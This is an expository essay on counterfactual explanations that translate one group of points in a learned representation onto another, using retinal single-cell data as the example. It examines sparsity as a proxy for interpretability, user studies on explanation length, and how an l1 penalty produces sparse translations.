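# Sparsity as a proxy for interpretability when explaining how two groups in a representation differ

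## Two groups of points and the transformation between them

In interpretable machine learning, an explanation is sparse if it involves only a few of the input features. Researchers often use sparsity to score how understandable an explanation is, so one that changes three features scores better than one that changes three hundred. This practice matters most when inputs have thousands of features, and it is clearly visible in comparisons of groups, where a model has arranged data points on a map and someone wants to know which input features account for the difference between two separate clumps.

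Such a map is a learned representation, the output of a function (usually a neural network) that turns an input with many features into a point in a space with far fewer dimensions. *Explaining Groups of Points in Low-Dimensional Representations* (Plumb, Terhorst and colleagues, 2020) describes a common workflow in data exploration, in which an analyst learns a representation, picks out groups of points in it, and examines the groups to find out what they represent. The paper defines the last step precisely in mathematical terms.

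Plumb and colleagues take their example from the mouse retina. Shekhar, Lapan and colleagues (2016), in *Comprehensive Classification of Retinal Bipolar Neurons by Single-Cell Transcriptomics*, measured gene activity in single cells, most of them bipolar cells, which pass signals from the photoreceptors on towards the brain. Their table covered 13,166 genes and 27,499 cells. They derived 26 clusters from it and, after checking cell shapes under the microscope, 15 types of bipolar cell. Plumb and colleagues used this table to train a model that places every cell in a plane, where the cells form visible groups. One can then ask, for instance, which genes separate Group 3 from Group 17.

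They used the model scvis, which Ding, Condon and Shah (2018) introduced for this kind of data in *Interpretable dimensionality reduction of single cell transcriptome data with deep generative models*. It learns a function from gene activity to position, so it can also place cells that were not in the training data. The older method t-SNE, used for many published pictures of single cells, assigns coordinates without learning such a function, so adding a cell normally means running it again. The function is essential for what follows because the analyst will want to know where a cell would land if its gene activity were different.

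### The problem in symbols

Write d for the number of input features and m for the number of dimensions of the representation. The learned function is r: ℝᵈ → ℝᵐ. For the retinal cells d is 13,166 and m is 2. The analyst marks out two regions of the representation, R₁ and R₂, and each region determines a group: X₁ contains the data points that r maps into R₁, and X₂ those that r maps into R₂. A transformation t takes an input and returns an altered input. The goal is

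r(t(x)) ∈ R₂ for every x in X₁.

If we change every member of the first group by the same rule and then apply r, the results should fall where the second group lies. A rule that does this describes a difference between the groups that is sufficient to turn the first into the second in the output of r.

This makes t a counterfactual explanation, which states what would have to change in the input for the outcome to change. Reijnaers, van de Pavert and colleagues (2021), in *[Re] Explaining Groups of Points in Low-Dimensional Representations*, a replication of the work, give the example of a refused loan that the bank would have granted had the applicant earned €422.86 more a month. That explanation applies to one person, whereas the same t has to work for every member of the first group, so Plumb and colleagues call it a global counterfactual explanation.

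The simplest kind of transformation is a translation,

t(x) = x + δ,

where δ is a vector of d numbers, the same for every point in the group. For the retinal cells δ has one entry per gene. A positive entry raises that gene's activity by the same amount in every cell, a negative one lowers it, and a zero leaves the gene alone. A person can read δ directly, at least if it is short enough.

### Why averages and significance tests disappoint

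The obvious candidate for δ is the mean difference, which is the average of X₂ minus the average of X₁ for each feature. It moves the centre of X₁ exactly onto the centre of X₂ in the input space. But a gene's average is rarely exactly the same in two groups of real cells, so the mean difference rarely leaves a gene unchanged. Plumb and colleagues report that it changes many hundreds of genes for the retinal cells. The calculation also doesn't use the function r, so it changes any gene that differs on average between the groups, even one that has almost no influence on where r puts a cell.

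Biologists more often run a statistical test on each gene and keep those that differ significantly. Shekhar and colleagues did this for two clusters that were each other's closest relatives, and found 139 genes whose activity differed more than twofold. Using markers from the comparison, they found that cells of one type lack the dendrite that bipolar cells normally extend towards the photoreceptors. But 139 genes is a long list for two nearly identical types. A list of significant genes is also not a transformation, because changing those genes together, by whatever amounts, might not move a cell from one group to the other.

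A more basic problem with the tests is that the analyst uses the same data to form the groups and to test for differences between them, which statisticians call double dipping. If a clustering algorithm splits a single cloud of cells in two, it puts high values of some genes on one side and low values on the other, and a test of those genes will find a difference that the split created.

Chen and Gao (2023), in *Testing for a difference in means of a single feature after clustering*, give a severe example of this problem. They took 833 immune cells of a single type from one donor, kept the 500 most variable genes, and used a standard algorithm to divide the cells into four clusters. There were presumably few real differences to find, but ordinary tests, at a nominal false discovery rate of 20 per cent, declared more than 60 per cent of the genes different. A corrected test that accounts for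 how the clusters arose found almost no significant differences. On a mixture of four distinct cell types, the two tests found similar numbers of significant genes, so the correction does not simply suppress every finding. Testing without this kind of correction is widespread. Neufeld, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Inference after latent variable estimation for single-cell RNA sequencing data*, found variants of it in the guides to Seurat and Monocle3, two popular software packages.

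Chen and Gao dealt with clusters formed directly on the genes. Mizui, Shiraishi and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Inference for Deep Clustering in Latent Spaces*, studied the workflow described above, in which a neural network compresses the data before clustering. On simulated noise with no groups in it, ordinary tests exceeded their nominal 5 per cent false positive rate in every setting, while a corrected test kept to that rate. The correction must account for both the network and the clustering algorithm, and it is valid only if the network was trained on separate data, which is often not the case in exploratory work. Reijnaers and colleagues, for example, trained their network on the entire dataset they then explained.

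Even a valid test may answer a different question from the analyst's. He and Allen (2026) point out in *Cluster LOCO* that the features that differ between clusters need not be the features that produced the clusters. Their method withholds one feature at a time and measures how much harder it becomes to predict the cluster labels of new data. Plumb and colleagues address the same gap differently, by including r in the definition of success, so that a gene belongs in δ if changing it helps to move the cells. This does not guarantee that the groups are real. If r had split a uniform population in two, some δ would probably still move one half onto the other, and it would correctly explain the model's output while misleading the analyst about the cells.

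### Two ways to measure the size of a translation

The sparsity of a translation is the number of non-zero entries in δ, written ‖δ‖₀ and known as the l0 count. A translation with at most k non-zero entries is k-sparse. The l1 norm, ‖δ‖₁, is the sum of the absolute sizes of the entries. People sometimes treat the two as interchangeable, and they are not. Take two translations of an input with four features:

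| δ | l0 count | l1 norm |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 3 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 4 | 2 |

The first explanation is simpler by the l0 count, and the second is simpler by the l1 norm. It isn't obvious which ranking a reader would agree with. The first fits into one short sentence, but it requires a large change in a single feature, and an input altered that much may not resemble anything in the data. The l1 norm also depends on units. If a weight is recorded in grams instead of kilograms, its entry in δ grows a thousandfold, while the count doesn't change. The algorithm of Plumb and colleagues uses both measures, penalising the l1 norm during its search and then enforcing the count by cutting δ down to k entries.

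### Correctness and coverage

A sparse δ is worth nothing if it fails to move the points. The zero vector is as sparse as a vector can be. To measure effectiveness, Plumb and colleagues check whether the transformed points land close to actual members of the target group, where close means that the squared distance in the representation is at most a threshold ε. They define two scores:

correctness(t) = the share of points x in X₁ for which some x′ in X₂ has ‖r(t(x)) − r(x′)‖² ≤ ε

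coverage(t) = the share of points x′ in X₂ for which some x in X₁ has ‖r(t(x)) − r(x′)‖² ≤ ε

The condition is the same in both. Correctness counts over the points that move, and coverage over the points they are supposed to reach.

A small invented example shows how the scores behave. Inputs have three features a, b and c, and r(a, b, c) = a + b, so the representation is a line and c does not affect it. The five members of X₁ lie at 0, 3, 6, 9 and 12 on this line, and the five members of X₂ lie at 18, 19, 20, 21 and 22. The mean of X₁ in feature space is (2, 4, 9) and the mean of X₂ is (12, 8, 3). The mean difference is therefore δ = (10, 4, −6), which moves every point of X₁ up the line by 10 + 4 = 14. With ε = 9, two points are close if they are at most 3 apart.

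| r(x) | r(t(x)) | Nearest point of X₂ | Squared distance | Close? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 18 | 16 | no |
| 3 | 17 | 18 | 1 | yes |
| 6 | 20 | 20 | 0 | yes |
| 9 | 23 | 22 | 1 | yes |
| 12 | 26 | 22 | 16 | no |

Three of the five transformed points land close to a target, so correctness is 0.6. Coverage is the fraction of targets that have a transformed point nearby. The target at 18 is one unit from the transformed point at 17, the targets at 19, 20 and 21 are within one unit of the point at 20, and the target at 22 is one unit from the point at 23. All five targets have a transformed point nearby, so coverage is 1.

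The scores differ because X₁ is three times as wide as X₂, and a translation moves a group without shrinking it. In the other direction, from X₂ to X₁ with −δ, correctness is 1 and coverage is 0.6. Reijnaers and colleagues note that the scores swap in this way whenever r is linear. Correctness alone would be too easy to satisfy. A rule that sent every member of X₂ to the spot at 0 would have a correctness of 1, but it would cover only the points at 0 and 3, for a coverage of 0.4.

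In this example, the mean difference changes more features than necessary and does not give the best scores. The translation (14, 0, 0) also moves every point by 14, so it gets the same scores while changing one feature instead of three. The −6 on feature c has no effect, since r does not depend on c. The translation (15, 0, 0) does better than either because the point that started at 0 now lands at 15, just within reach of 18. This raises correctness to 0.8 and leaves coverage at 1. No translation can score 1 on both, because the first group is 12 units wide and the stretch of line within reach of a target is only 10.

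Both scores are meaningful only if ε is well chosen. In the invented case, raising ε from 9 to 16 gives the mean difference a correctness of 1, and raising it to 324 gives the same score to the translation that changes nothing. Plumb and colleagues choose ε by comparing each group with itself, so that nearly every point has a close neighbour in its own group. In the invented case, 9 is the smallest value at which every point has one. In the replication by Reijnaers and colleagues, this self-comparison averaged between 0.96 and 1.00 on six datasets for the type of network that Plumb and colleagues used. Values below 1 suggest that a point does not count as its own neighbour.

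The check rules out an ε that is too small but, as Reijnaers and colleagues object, not one that is too large. They therefore rescaled each representation to a fixed variance of 10 before applying thresholds between 0.75 and 1.75. The choice of groups also matters. Plumb and colleagues selected theirs by hand, and when the replicators retrained the model for a small dataset of iris flowers and selected new groups, coverage was 0.66, compared with the original 0.833.

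### A count in place of understanding

Given r, the data and a sensible ε, a computer can quickly score any proposed δ for effectiveness. No similar score exists for interpretability, meaning how well a person can understand and use the explanation. Whether a biologist learns from δ what separates two cell types depends on δ and also on which genes she recognises, how many she can keep in mind, and what she wants to do next. Measuring this would require testing what people learn from explanations, which an algorithm cannot do for each of the thousands of candidate vectors it considers.

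Plumb and colleagues therefore use sparsity as a "proxy metric" for interpretability, meaning an easily measured quantity that takes the place of one that is hard to measure. This replaces the vague goal of an understandable explanation with a problem a computer can work on, which is to find a translation with high correctness and coverage among all those that change at most k features. It also relies on the assumption that people understand an explanation better the fewer features it changes, which no calculation with r, δ and ε can test.

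## Why changed features are counted, and what studies with people show

Researchers prefer explanations that change few features for several reasons. Some value the count because it is easy to compute, some because they expect real differences to be simple, and some because a person may have to carry out the changes. Others appeal to the limits of human memory, the only one of these reasons that concerns whether a reader understands the explanation.

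### The count as a measurement

In *Explaining Groups of Points in Low-Dimensional Representations*, Plumb and colleagues use only translations as explanations because "their interpretability can be easily measured using sparsity". Counting the changed features takes very little computation, and two laboratories that count the same vector get the same number. The drawback is that the number doesn't depend on the reader, so a list of twelve genes scores twelve for both a retina specialist and a first-year student.

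Kulinski and Inouye (2023), in *Towards Explaining Distribution Shifts*, use the count more modestly. Their problem is closely related: a dataset has changed, for instance because sales fell from one month to the next, and an operator wants to know how. They explain the change with a map T that moves points from the old distribution towards the new one. Kulinski and Inouye do not try to measure how interpretable any single map is, and only rank maps against each other. If T₁ moves points along k₁ features and T₂ along k₂, their rule is

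if k₁ ≤ k₂, then Inter(T₁) ≥ Inter(T₂),

where Inter(T) is the interpretability of T. A map that moves points along 10 features is thus at least as interpretable as a similar one that moves them along 100. They apply the same rule to maps that divide the data into k clusters and shift each cluster by its own vector, so that 5 clusters rank above 10. They call the ordering partial, and it holds only within one class of maps. It gives no answer to whether 5 clusters are easier to follow than 10 features.

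This ranking rule assumes less than a score would, because it doesn't require deciding whether 10 features are few enough, or how much better 10 is than 100. But it still assumes that people never find the longer of two explanations easier to understand. It also makes two maps of the same class equally interpretable whenever they have the same k, whichever features they move, because the rule then applies in both directions. Kulinski and Inouye assert the rule without testing it. Measuring how interpretable an individual explanation is would take "expensive context-specific human evaluations", which they declare out of scope.

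The rule is easiest to accept when the shorter explanation is the longer one with some entries removed, because the reader has less to read and nothing new to understand. Even then there could be exceptions. Suppose a model would put a house in a higher price class if it had 40 more square metres and two more rooms. A reader might find both changes together easier to picture than the 40 square metres alone.

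### What the memory experiments measured

In *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations*, Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021) surveyed 100 methods for generating counterfactual explanations and the evidence for them. They found general agreement that good explanations are sparse, but this agreement rested on intuition, sometimes with what they call a "hand-wave" to psychological research on working memory, visual memory or category learning. They illustrate the intuition by contrasting an explanation that a house would double in price with two more rooms and a bigger garden with one that also lists a larger bathroom, a wider entrance hall and a two-car garage.

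The best-known papers on the limits of working memory are George Miller's "The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two" (1956) and Nelson Cowan's "The magical number 4 in short-term memory" (2001). Miller drew on two kinds of experiment. In some, people heard one tone at a time and had to say which tone of a known set it was, and they began to make mistakes once the set contained more than about six. In others, people heard a string of digits, letters or words once and repeated it in order, which most could do for around seven items. Cowan focused on experiments that prevented people from rehearsing or grouping the items, and put the limit at about four. The limit on recall applies to chunks, which are groups of items that a person already knows as a unit. For example, the letters F, B and I count as one chunk for someone who has heard of the FBI.

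Reading a translation differs from reciting a list from memory, because a biologist has δ on her screen and can look at any entry again. She does have to keep several entries in mind while she works out what they have in common, and some limit surely applies there. But if the limit is on chunks, the number of chunks that twenty genes form depends on what she knows about them.

The numbers of features that researchers accept in practice also have little to do with four or seven. Keane and colleagues found that most authors commit to no particular level of sparsity, and that those who do range from 1 or 2 changed features to between 8 and 30. In one illustration, Plumb and colleagues cut the mean difference between two groups of retinal cells down to its 250 largest entries and describe the result as "sparse enough to be human interpretable", although it no longer moves the cells to the right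 place. Memory research supports the view that nobody can take in many hundreds of gene changes at once. But it provides very little evidence on whether 3 changes are better than 10, or 50 better than 250, and an algorithm that penalises length makes these comparisons.

### Few causes, and few things to do

Plumb and colleagues give another reason for sparsity. They hope that the explanation models something real, and real phenomena often have a simple structure in which few things matter. If two cell types differ in only a handful of genes, a short explanation is more likely to name the right ones, whether or not people find it easier to read.

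How often the premise holds is an empirical question, and the retinal data are not encouraging, since 139 genes separated two closely related clusters. A short translation that works is also weak evidence that the real difference is small. Because r outputs only a few coordinates, changing a few features can be enough to produce the required movement even where the groups differ in many, as in the invented example of the previous section. If r were linear and mapped cells to a plane, changing two genes would generally be enough to move one group's average exactly onto the other's, however many genes distinguish the cell types.

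Another reason for counting changed features comes from the original setting of most counterfactual explanations, where a person has been refused something and wants to know how to get it. In *FCx*, Markou, Kalogeraki and Gunopulos (2026) present an algorithm for such cases that minimises the number of changed features "to make the explanation more interpretable for the end-user". They also argue that people prefer to get the outcome they want with as few adjustments as possible. That is a sensible reason to count changes if the reader has to carry them out, but it doesn't apply to groups of retinal cells, where the analyst wants to know what distinguishes the groups and usually doesn't plan to turn one into the other.

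Work on images also equates sparse with understandable. In *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) explain an image classifier by altering a picture until the classifier changes its answer. They want such explanations to be faithful to the model, understandable, and sufficient for someone to act on. They characterise understandability by sparseness, meaning that only a few features change, and require those features to be "in an interpretable latent space", a representation whose dimensions mean something to a person.

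Bender and colleagues illustrate the condition with a photograph of a face that a model places on the border between smiling and serious. Faint changes to many unrelated pixels could change the model's decision, even though the total change would be very small. Bender and colleagues prefer a decisive change to the mouth that leaves everything else alone. This means preferring a low l0 count, the number of features changed, over a small total change, provided that the features counted are parts of the face and not pixels. Their algorithm only approximates this preference, by penalising the l1 distance between the two pictures and repeatedly restoring parts of the altered picture to the original.

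### Which explanations people rate highly

Some experiments measure how much people like an explanation, others whether people can use it to predict what the model will do, and others whether it leads them to a correct judgement. People can like an explanation without learning anything from it, and they can learn to predict a model's output without noticing when the model is wrong.

There are few user studies of any kind on counterfactual explanations. Keane and colleagues found them in 36 of the 117 papers they examined. Only about a fifth of the 100 methods had been tested directly on people, and only 7 of the papers that proposed a method compared it with another in a user study. The studies that found a general benefit from counterfactual explanations used ones with a single changed feature, so they don't show whether the number of changed features matters.

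According to Keane and colleagues, a group at the University of Ulm ran the first direct tests of explanation length, varying the median number of changed features over a series of studies. People rated explanations with two or three changes much higher than those with one. If that is right, Kulinski and Inouye's ordering is wrong at the top, where it ranks one change at least as high as two.

Keane and colleagues cite two papers for this result: Förster, Klier and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, and a companion paper of the same year, *Fostering Human Agency*. In the first, 164 participants evaluated explanations from several representative methods, and the researchers concluded that concreteness, coherence and relevance were decisive, but did not list brevity. Explanations from different methods probably also differed in more than length, so it is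 hard to attribute the better ratings to the number of changes alone.

The group's next study, *Capturing Users’ Reality* (2021), shows the difficulty. Förster, Hühn and colleagues trained a neural network on 44,957 houses for sale in Germany to sort them into eight price classes. They explained its answers with a standard method, which looked for a small change that would move a house to another class, and with their own method, which also favoured altered houses that resembled real ones. In one example, the network put a house in need of renovation in the €200,000 to €350,000 class. The new method moved it to the €600,000 to €800,000 class by making it well kept, replacing central heating with floor heating, adding two parking spaces and enlarging it from 163 to 170 square metres.

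The new method's explanations changed a median of 6 features, compared with 3 for the standard method. The researchers showed 46 students pairs of original and altered houses and asked whether the houses differed in too many variables, and whether they differed in exactly the variables that explain the difference in price. In 63 per cent of the comparisons, the students agreed more strongly that the new method's explanation changed too much. But they also rated the new method's explanation as better suited to explaining the price, again in 63 per cent of the comparisons.

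Both results reach only the 10 per cent level of significance, and the explanations differed in more than length. Participants rated realism from 0 to 3, giving the new method's houses 1.78, the standard method's 1.50 and real houses from the data 1.70. They may have liked the realism of the new method's houses and tolerated the longer explanations. Even so, the example casts some doubt on the proxy, because counting changed features ranks the two methods in the opposite order from participants' judgements of how well each explained the price.

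Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, using models that classify mushrooms as edible or poisonous, predict obesity levels from habits and physical condition, and predict heart disease. They selected 85 counterfactual explanations and showed each as a table with the changed features highlighted. They recruited 167 participants online, and about 24 of them rated each explanation. Participants judged whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, sufficiently detailed and satisfying, and whether the model's prediction seemed accurate. The five ratings correlated strongly enough for the researchers to average them into one quality score.

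Across all 85 explanations, the number of changed features had almost no relation to this score, with a correlation below 0.1 in size. The separate datasets gave different pictures:

- For the mushrooms, several measures, including the number of changed features, had correlations between −0.38 and −0.64 with satisfaction, sufficiency of detail and the overall score. Liedeker and colleagues interpret this as a preference for fewer and smaller changes.
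- For obesity, most correlations were positive. Ratings rose with the variety of the changed features and with how many of the model's most important features the explanation covered, which suggests a preference for fuller explanations.
- For heart disease, they found no significant relation with any measure.

The answer scale ran from 1 for "definitely yes" to 4 for "definitely no", so a lower number is a better rating. This makes the signs of the correlations a little puzzling. Unless the researchers reversed the scale before computing them, the negative values for mushrooms would mean that people preferred more changes. Either way, the relation varies between datasets, which is a serious problem for a measure that researchers apply in the same way to every dataset.

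A weak general preference for short explanations could still exist, because with 25 or 30 explanations per dataset the study could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.5 or more. Liedeker and colleagues argue that a measure with a correlation below 0.3 would have limited practical use as a stand-in for human judgement anyway, which seems right. They also tried to predict the ratings from every combination of seven automatic measures, including the number of changes, their total size and their closeness to real data. Linear models did worse than guessing the average rating every time.

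Other work also suggests that the quality of an explanation does not rise or fall steadily with its length. In *An Empirical Investigation of Users’ Assessment of XAI Explanations* (2024), Liedeker, Düsing and colleagues compared feature attributions, which state how much each feature contributed to a prediction, with simple and complex counterfactuals. They describe a "sweet spot" of complexity. In *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025), Ahn, Lin and colleagues observe that findings are inconsistent even for properties researchers widely regard as human-friendly, such as selecting only some of the causes.

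### What people change when they write the explanation

Researchers can ask people to produce counterfactuals instead of rating them. In two studies with handwritten digits and simple doodles, Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022, *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*) had people explain a model's misclassifications by editing the images, then compared the edits with the output of several algorithms.

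One of the algorithms, which they call Min-Edit, searches for an altered image I′ that minimises

(b(I′) − p)² + λ‖I − I′‖₁,

where I is the original image, b(I′) is the probability that the model gives to the desired class, and p is the probability that the user wants it to give. The left-hand term pushes the model towards the new answer. The right-hand term is the total change over all pixels, and λ sets how much that change matters. People did nothing of the kind. They made larger and more meaningful edits, and their images ended up closer to a typical member of the other class.

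This is good evidence that people do not try to minimise pixel changes. It is weaker evidence about the number of changes, because Min-Edit penalises the l1 norm rather than a count, and because pixels may be the wrong unit to count. A person who closes the gap in a badly drawn 9 changes dozens of pixels but makes only one stroke, so the edit is as sparse as possible when counted in strokes. Delaney and colleagues also infer which explanations people want to read from the edits people draw, and the two might differ.

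Their result is still relevant to comparisons between groups. Changing a point into a typical member of the other class is similar to applying the mean difference, which moves one group to the centre of the other in every feature. A translation that changes as few features as possible leaves most of the original point unchanged. People who compare two groups may want to know what a typical member of each is like, and a minimal set of changes is not designed to show this.

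### Predicting the model and being right

The best evidence for small models comes from tasks in which people have to work something out. Liedeker, Düsing and colleagues cite an experiment in which Huysmans and colleagues tested people with decision tables, trees and rules. People answered less accurately and less confidently when these representations were larger.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran experiments in which people estimated apartment prices with the help of a model that used either two or eight features. Some participants could see how the model calculated its answer. Participants predicted the model's output best when it used two features and they could see the calculation. But their own decisions did not improve, and they did not follow the model more closely when doing so would have helped them. Participants who could see the calculation were also worse at noticing when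 the model had made a serious mistake.

In experiments with rule-based explanations, Lage and colleagues found that newly defined concepts slowed people down more than repeated mentions of the same variable, so two explanations of equal length could require different amounts of work.

Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, varied the number of features shown in an explanation from 1 to 19. They recruited 796 people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and showed them explanations of models that predict the price of Airbnb listings. In each of ten comparisons, participants saw bar charts of the most important features for two models and had to say which model would be more accurate in practice. One model was trained on listings in New York and the other on listings in Los Angeles. The researchers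 tested both on New York listings, so the New York model was the right answer.

The number of features had no detectable effect on whether people chose correctly. In a statistical model of the answers, its estimated effect on the log-odds of a correct choice was 0.02, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.03 to 0.06. Dinu and colleagues contrast this with the result of Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, and question whether being able to predict a model's output is a good substitute for understanding the model.

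The length of the explanations may also have made little difference because the participants seem to have learned little from any of the charts. Participants who saw randomly generated importance scores chose correctly 54.8 per cent of the time. With real scores, they chose correctly 50.9 per cent of the time for ridge regression, a simple linear model, and 61.6 per cent for SHAP, a popular attribution method. The experiment counts against the idea that shortening an explanation is enough to make it useful, but it can't show that length would be irrelevant in a good explanation.

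### Explanations for a whole group

All of these experiments concern single cases or whole models. *Explaining Groups of Instances Counterfactually for XAI* (Warren, Keane and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to testing group explanations. The idea came from dairy farmers trying out a system that predicts disease in cows. The farmers often saw the same prediction for several similar animals, and said that one explanation for the whole group would tell them more about the herd than a separate explanation for each animal.

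For the experiment, Warren and colleagues replaced cows with people from census data and trained a model to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. An individual explanation might tell a participant that Tom would have been in the higher-income class if he worked 50 hours a week instead of 43, Mary if she worked 62 instead of 40, and Joe if he worked 45 instead of 22. A group explanation gives all three the same target of 50 hours. These examples change only working hours, but every explanation in the experiment changed exactly two features, such as working hours and education.

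The researchers assigned 207 people to one of three conditions. One set of participants saw individual explanations, another saw group explanations, and the remaining participants saw group explanations with a hint that the person belonged to a group with similar characteristics. Everyone first practised on 40 cases with explanations and then predicted the model's answer for 40 new cases without them. The average results were:

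| Measure | Individual | Group | Group with hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions on new cases | 0.816 | 0.839 | 0.832 |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.96 | 3.94 | 4.05 |
| Satisfaction (sum of 8 questions) | 26.6 | 25.8 | 28.5 |
| Trust (sum of 8 questions) | 24.3 | 24.8 | 25.9 |

Participants' average accuracy rose from 79.5 per cent in practice to 82.9 per cent on the new cases. The conditions did not differ significantly on any of the four measures, though a test for a rising trend from left to right was significant for each. Accuracy was already about 80 per cent in practice, which left little room for a better explanation to raise it. Participants given group explanations without a hint had the highest average accuracy and the lowest average satisfaction, so a study that measured only satisfaction would have ranked those explanations last.

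The accuracy score also needs careful interpretation, because Warren and colleagues chose only cases that the model had classified correctly. A participant who correctly predicted the model's output was therefore also right about the person's income, so the experiment can't show whether group explanations would help someone catch the model's errors. In the apartment-price experiments, seeing the calculation made people worse at catching errors.

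The main limitation for the question of sparsity is that the number of changed features was always two, because Warren and colleagues held it constant to make the conditions comparable. Their group explanation moves everyone to the same value, which means 7 more hours for Tom, 10 for Mary and 28 for Joe. It is therefore also not a translation, which would add the same number of hours for each person. Warren and colleagues mention the method of Plumb and colleagues, and describe it as solving a different problem for a different user, the developer of a model.

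Warren and colleagues also describe a smaller study of group-level explanations, in which Rawal and Lakkaraju gave 21 people sets of rules that summarise what different subgroups would have to change to get a better decision. The rules, which were not translations either, seemed to help people detect bias in a model, but Warren and colleagues doubt the study was large enough to establish this.

None of these experiments gave people a translation between two groups and tested what they understood. Plumb and colleagues measured the correctness, coverage and sparsity of their translations and checked them against patterns they expected in the data. Most of the evidence on explanation length comes from explanations of single predictions in everyday domains, where there are few features and a lay reader knows what each one means. The largest of the three datasets in the 2026 rating study had 22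 features and the Airbnb data had at most 27, while a translation between groups of retinal cells selects from 13,166 genes.

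## How a transformation that changes few features is found

An analyst who wants a translation between two groups of retinal cells that changes only a few genes can't try every possibility. There are more than 3 × 10¹⁸ ways to choose five of the 13,166 genes, and each choice leaves five amounts to set. Plumb and colleagues instead start with a δ of all zeros and improve it in small steps, following the slope of a formula whose value is low when δ moves the group to the right place and changes little. Neither correctness nor the number of changed features has a usable slope, so the formula contains a substitute for each.

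### Comparing averages instead of counting points

In the earlier invented example, r(a, b, c) = a + b, the first group lies at 0, 3, 6, 9 and 12, the second lies at 18 to 22, and two points are close if they are at most 3 apart. Translating the first group by 1, 2 or 2.9 gives a correctness of 0. Translating it by 3 raises correctness to 0.2, because the point that started at 12 moves to 15, which is close to the point at 18. If an algorithm started from zero and made small changes, none of them would improve correctness, so the algorithm would have no indication of which way to go.

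Plumb and colleagues therefore replace the count of close points with the squared distance between the average of the moved group and the average of the target group. In the example the averages are 6 and 20, so moving the first group by s gives (14 − s)², which decreases as s approaches 14 from any starting point. The translation that minimizes this distance may not have the highest correctness. In the example, a movement of 15 has a higher correctness than a movement of 14.

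Suppose first that r is linear, so that r(x) = Ax for a matrix A with m rows and d columns. Column j of A gives the movement in the representation when feature j rises by one unit. Adding δ to every point of the first group moves the group's average by Aδ, so the averages coincide if

Aδ = r̄₂ − r̄₁,

where r̄₁ and r̄₂ are the average positions of the two groups in the representation. For cells in a plane, this is two equations in 13,166 unknowns. It has infinitely many solutions, because adding any vector z with Az = 0 to one solution gives another. The mean difference is one of them, and the problem is to find one with few non-zero entries.

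### Why a small l1 norm gives a short explanation

The same equation arises in compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing that reconstructs a signal, such as an image, from far fewer measurements than the signal has entries. This is possible if most of the entries are zero and the measurements mix the entries suitably. The reconstruction should then be the sparsest signal that fits the measurements. *Nullspace Property for Optimality of Minimum Frame Angle Under Invertible Linear Operators* (2016) notes that finding this signal directly is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast on every large case.

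The usual way out is to look for the solution with the smallest l1 norm, a method called basis pursuit. Unlike the l0 count, the l1 norm changes gradually as the entries change, and a computer can minimise it efficiently. A small example shows why it tends to produce zeros. Let A = (2, 1, 1) and let the gap between the two averages be 2, so that δ must satisfy 2δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃ = 2. Four of the solutions are:

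| δ | Features changed | l1 norm | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.67, 0.33, 0.33) | 3 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1, 1) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| (0, 2, 0) | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The solution (0.67, 0.33, 0.33) has the smallest sum of squares, and therefore the smallest l2 norm, the ordinary length of a vector. One large entry adds more to the sum of squares than several small entries with the same total, so minimising the l2 norm spreads the change over all the features. The l1 norm grows by the same amount for each unit of change, whichever feature changes. A unit of change in feature 1 moves the group twice as far as a unit in feature 2 or 3, so the solution with the smallest l1 norm changes only feature 1.

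*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) gives a geometric picture with two features. The solutions of x₁ + 2x₂ = 1 form a straight line. A circle growing around the origin first touches this line at (0.2, 0.4), where both features change. Points with equal l1 norm form a diamond with its corners on the axes, and a growing diamond first touches the line at the corner (0, 0.5), where x₁ is zero.

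Plumb and colleagues do not require the averages to coincide exactly. They add the l1 norm to the squared distance as a penalty, with a weight λ. For the example with three features this gives

(2δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃ − 2)² + λ(|δ₁| + |δ₂| + |δ₃|).

For a positive λ, the minimum has δ₂ = δ₃ = 0. The slope in the direction of δ₁ is then 8δ₁ − 8 + λ, which is zero at δ₁ = 1 − λ/8. With λ = 1, δ₁ is 0.875 and the group moves 1.75 instead of 2. From λ = 8 upwards, the group doesn't move. So the penalty selects a feature, but it also makes the required change in that feature look too small.

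### The chosen feature depends on the units

Suppose feature 2 is a length, and its unit is changed from millimetres to centimetres. One unit of feature 2 now moves the group ten times as far, so A becomes (2, 10, 1). The solution with the smallest l1 norm is now (0, 0.2, 0), with a norm of 0.2, so the explanation uses feature 2 instead of feature 1, even though the objects, the groups and their positions in the representation are unchanged. Both explanations change one feature, so counting the changed features would not detect the switch.

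Neither answer is more correct, because the l1 norm weighs changes in different features against each other and the features' units set the weights. A common remedy is to divide each feature by its standard deviation, so that the norm penalizes a change of one standard deviation equally in every feature. This scaling is also a choice, because it penalizes a given absolute change more in a gene that hardly varies, which may or may not match what a biologist would call a large change.

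Units can also affect the representation itself. Reijnaers and colleagues applied principal component analysis (PCA), a linear method that finds the directions in which data vary most, to 13 measurements of wines, and a single direction accounted for 99.81 per cent of the variance. Units are a more likely explanation for this than their conclusion that the chemical composition of wine depends on only one latent variable. In this dataset, the amino acid proline has values from the hundreds to well over a thousand, while most of the other measurements are below 30, so PCA on the raw numbers finds little except proline.

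### Representations that are not linear

For a general r, Plumb and colleagues minimise

loss(δ) = ‖r(x̄₁ + δ) − r̄₂‖² + λ‖δ‖₁,

where x̄₁ is the average input of the first group. If r is linear, this reduces to the formula above. If r is a neural network, a computer can obtain the slope of the first term by the same calculation that it uses to train the network. The only requirement is that r is differentiable, so that it has a slope to follow.

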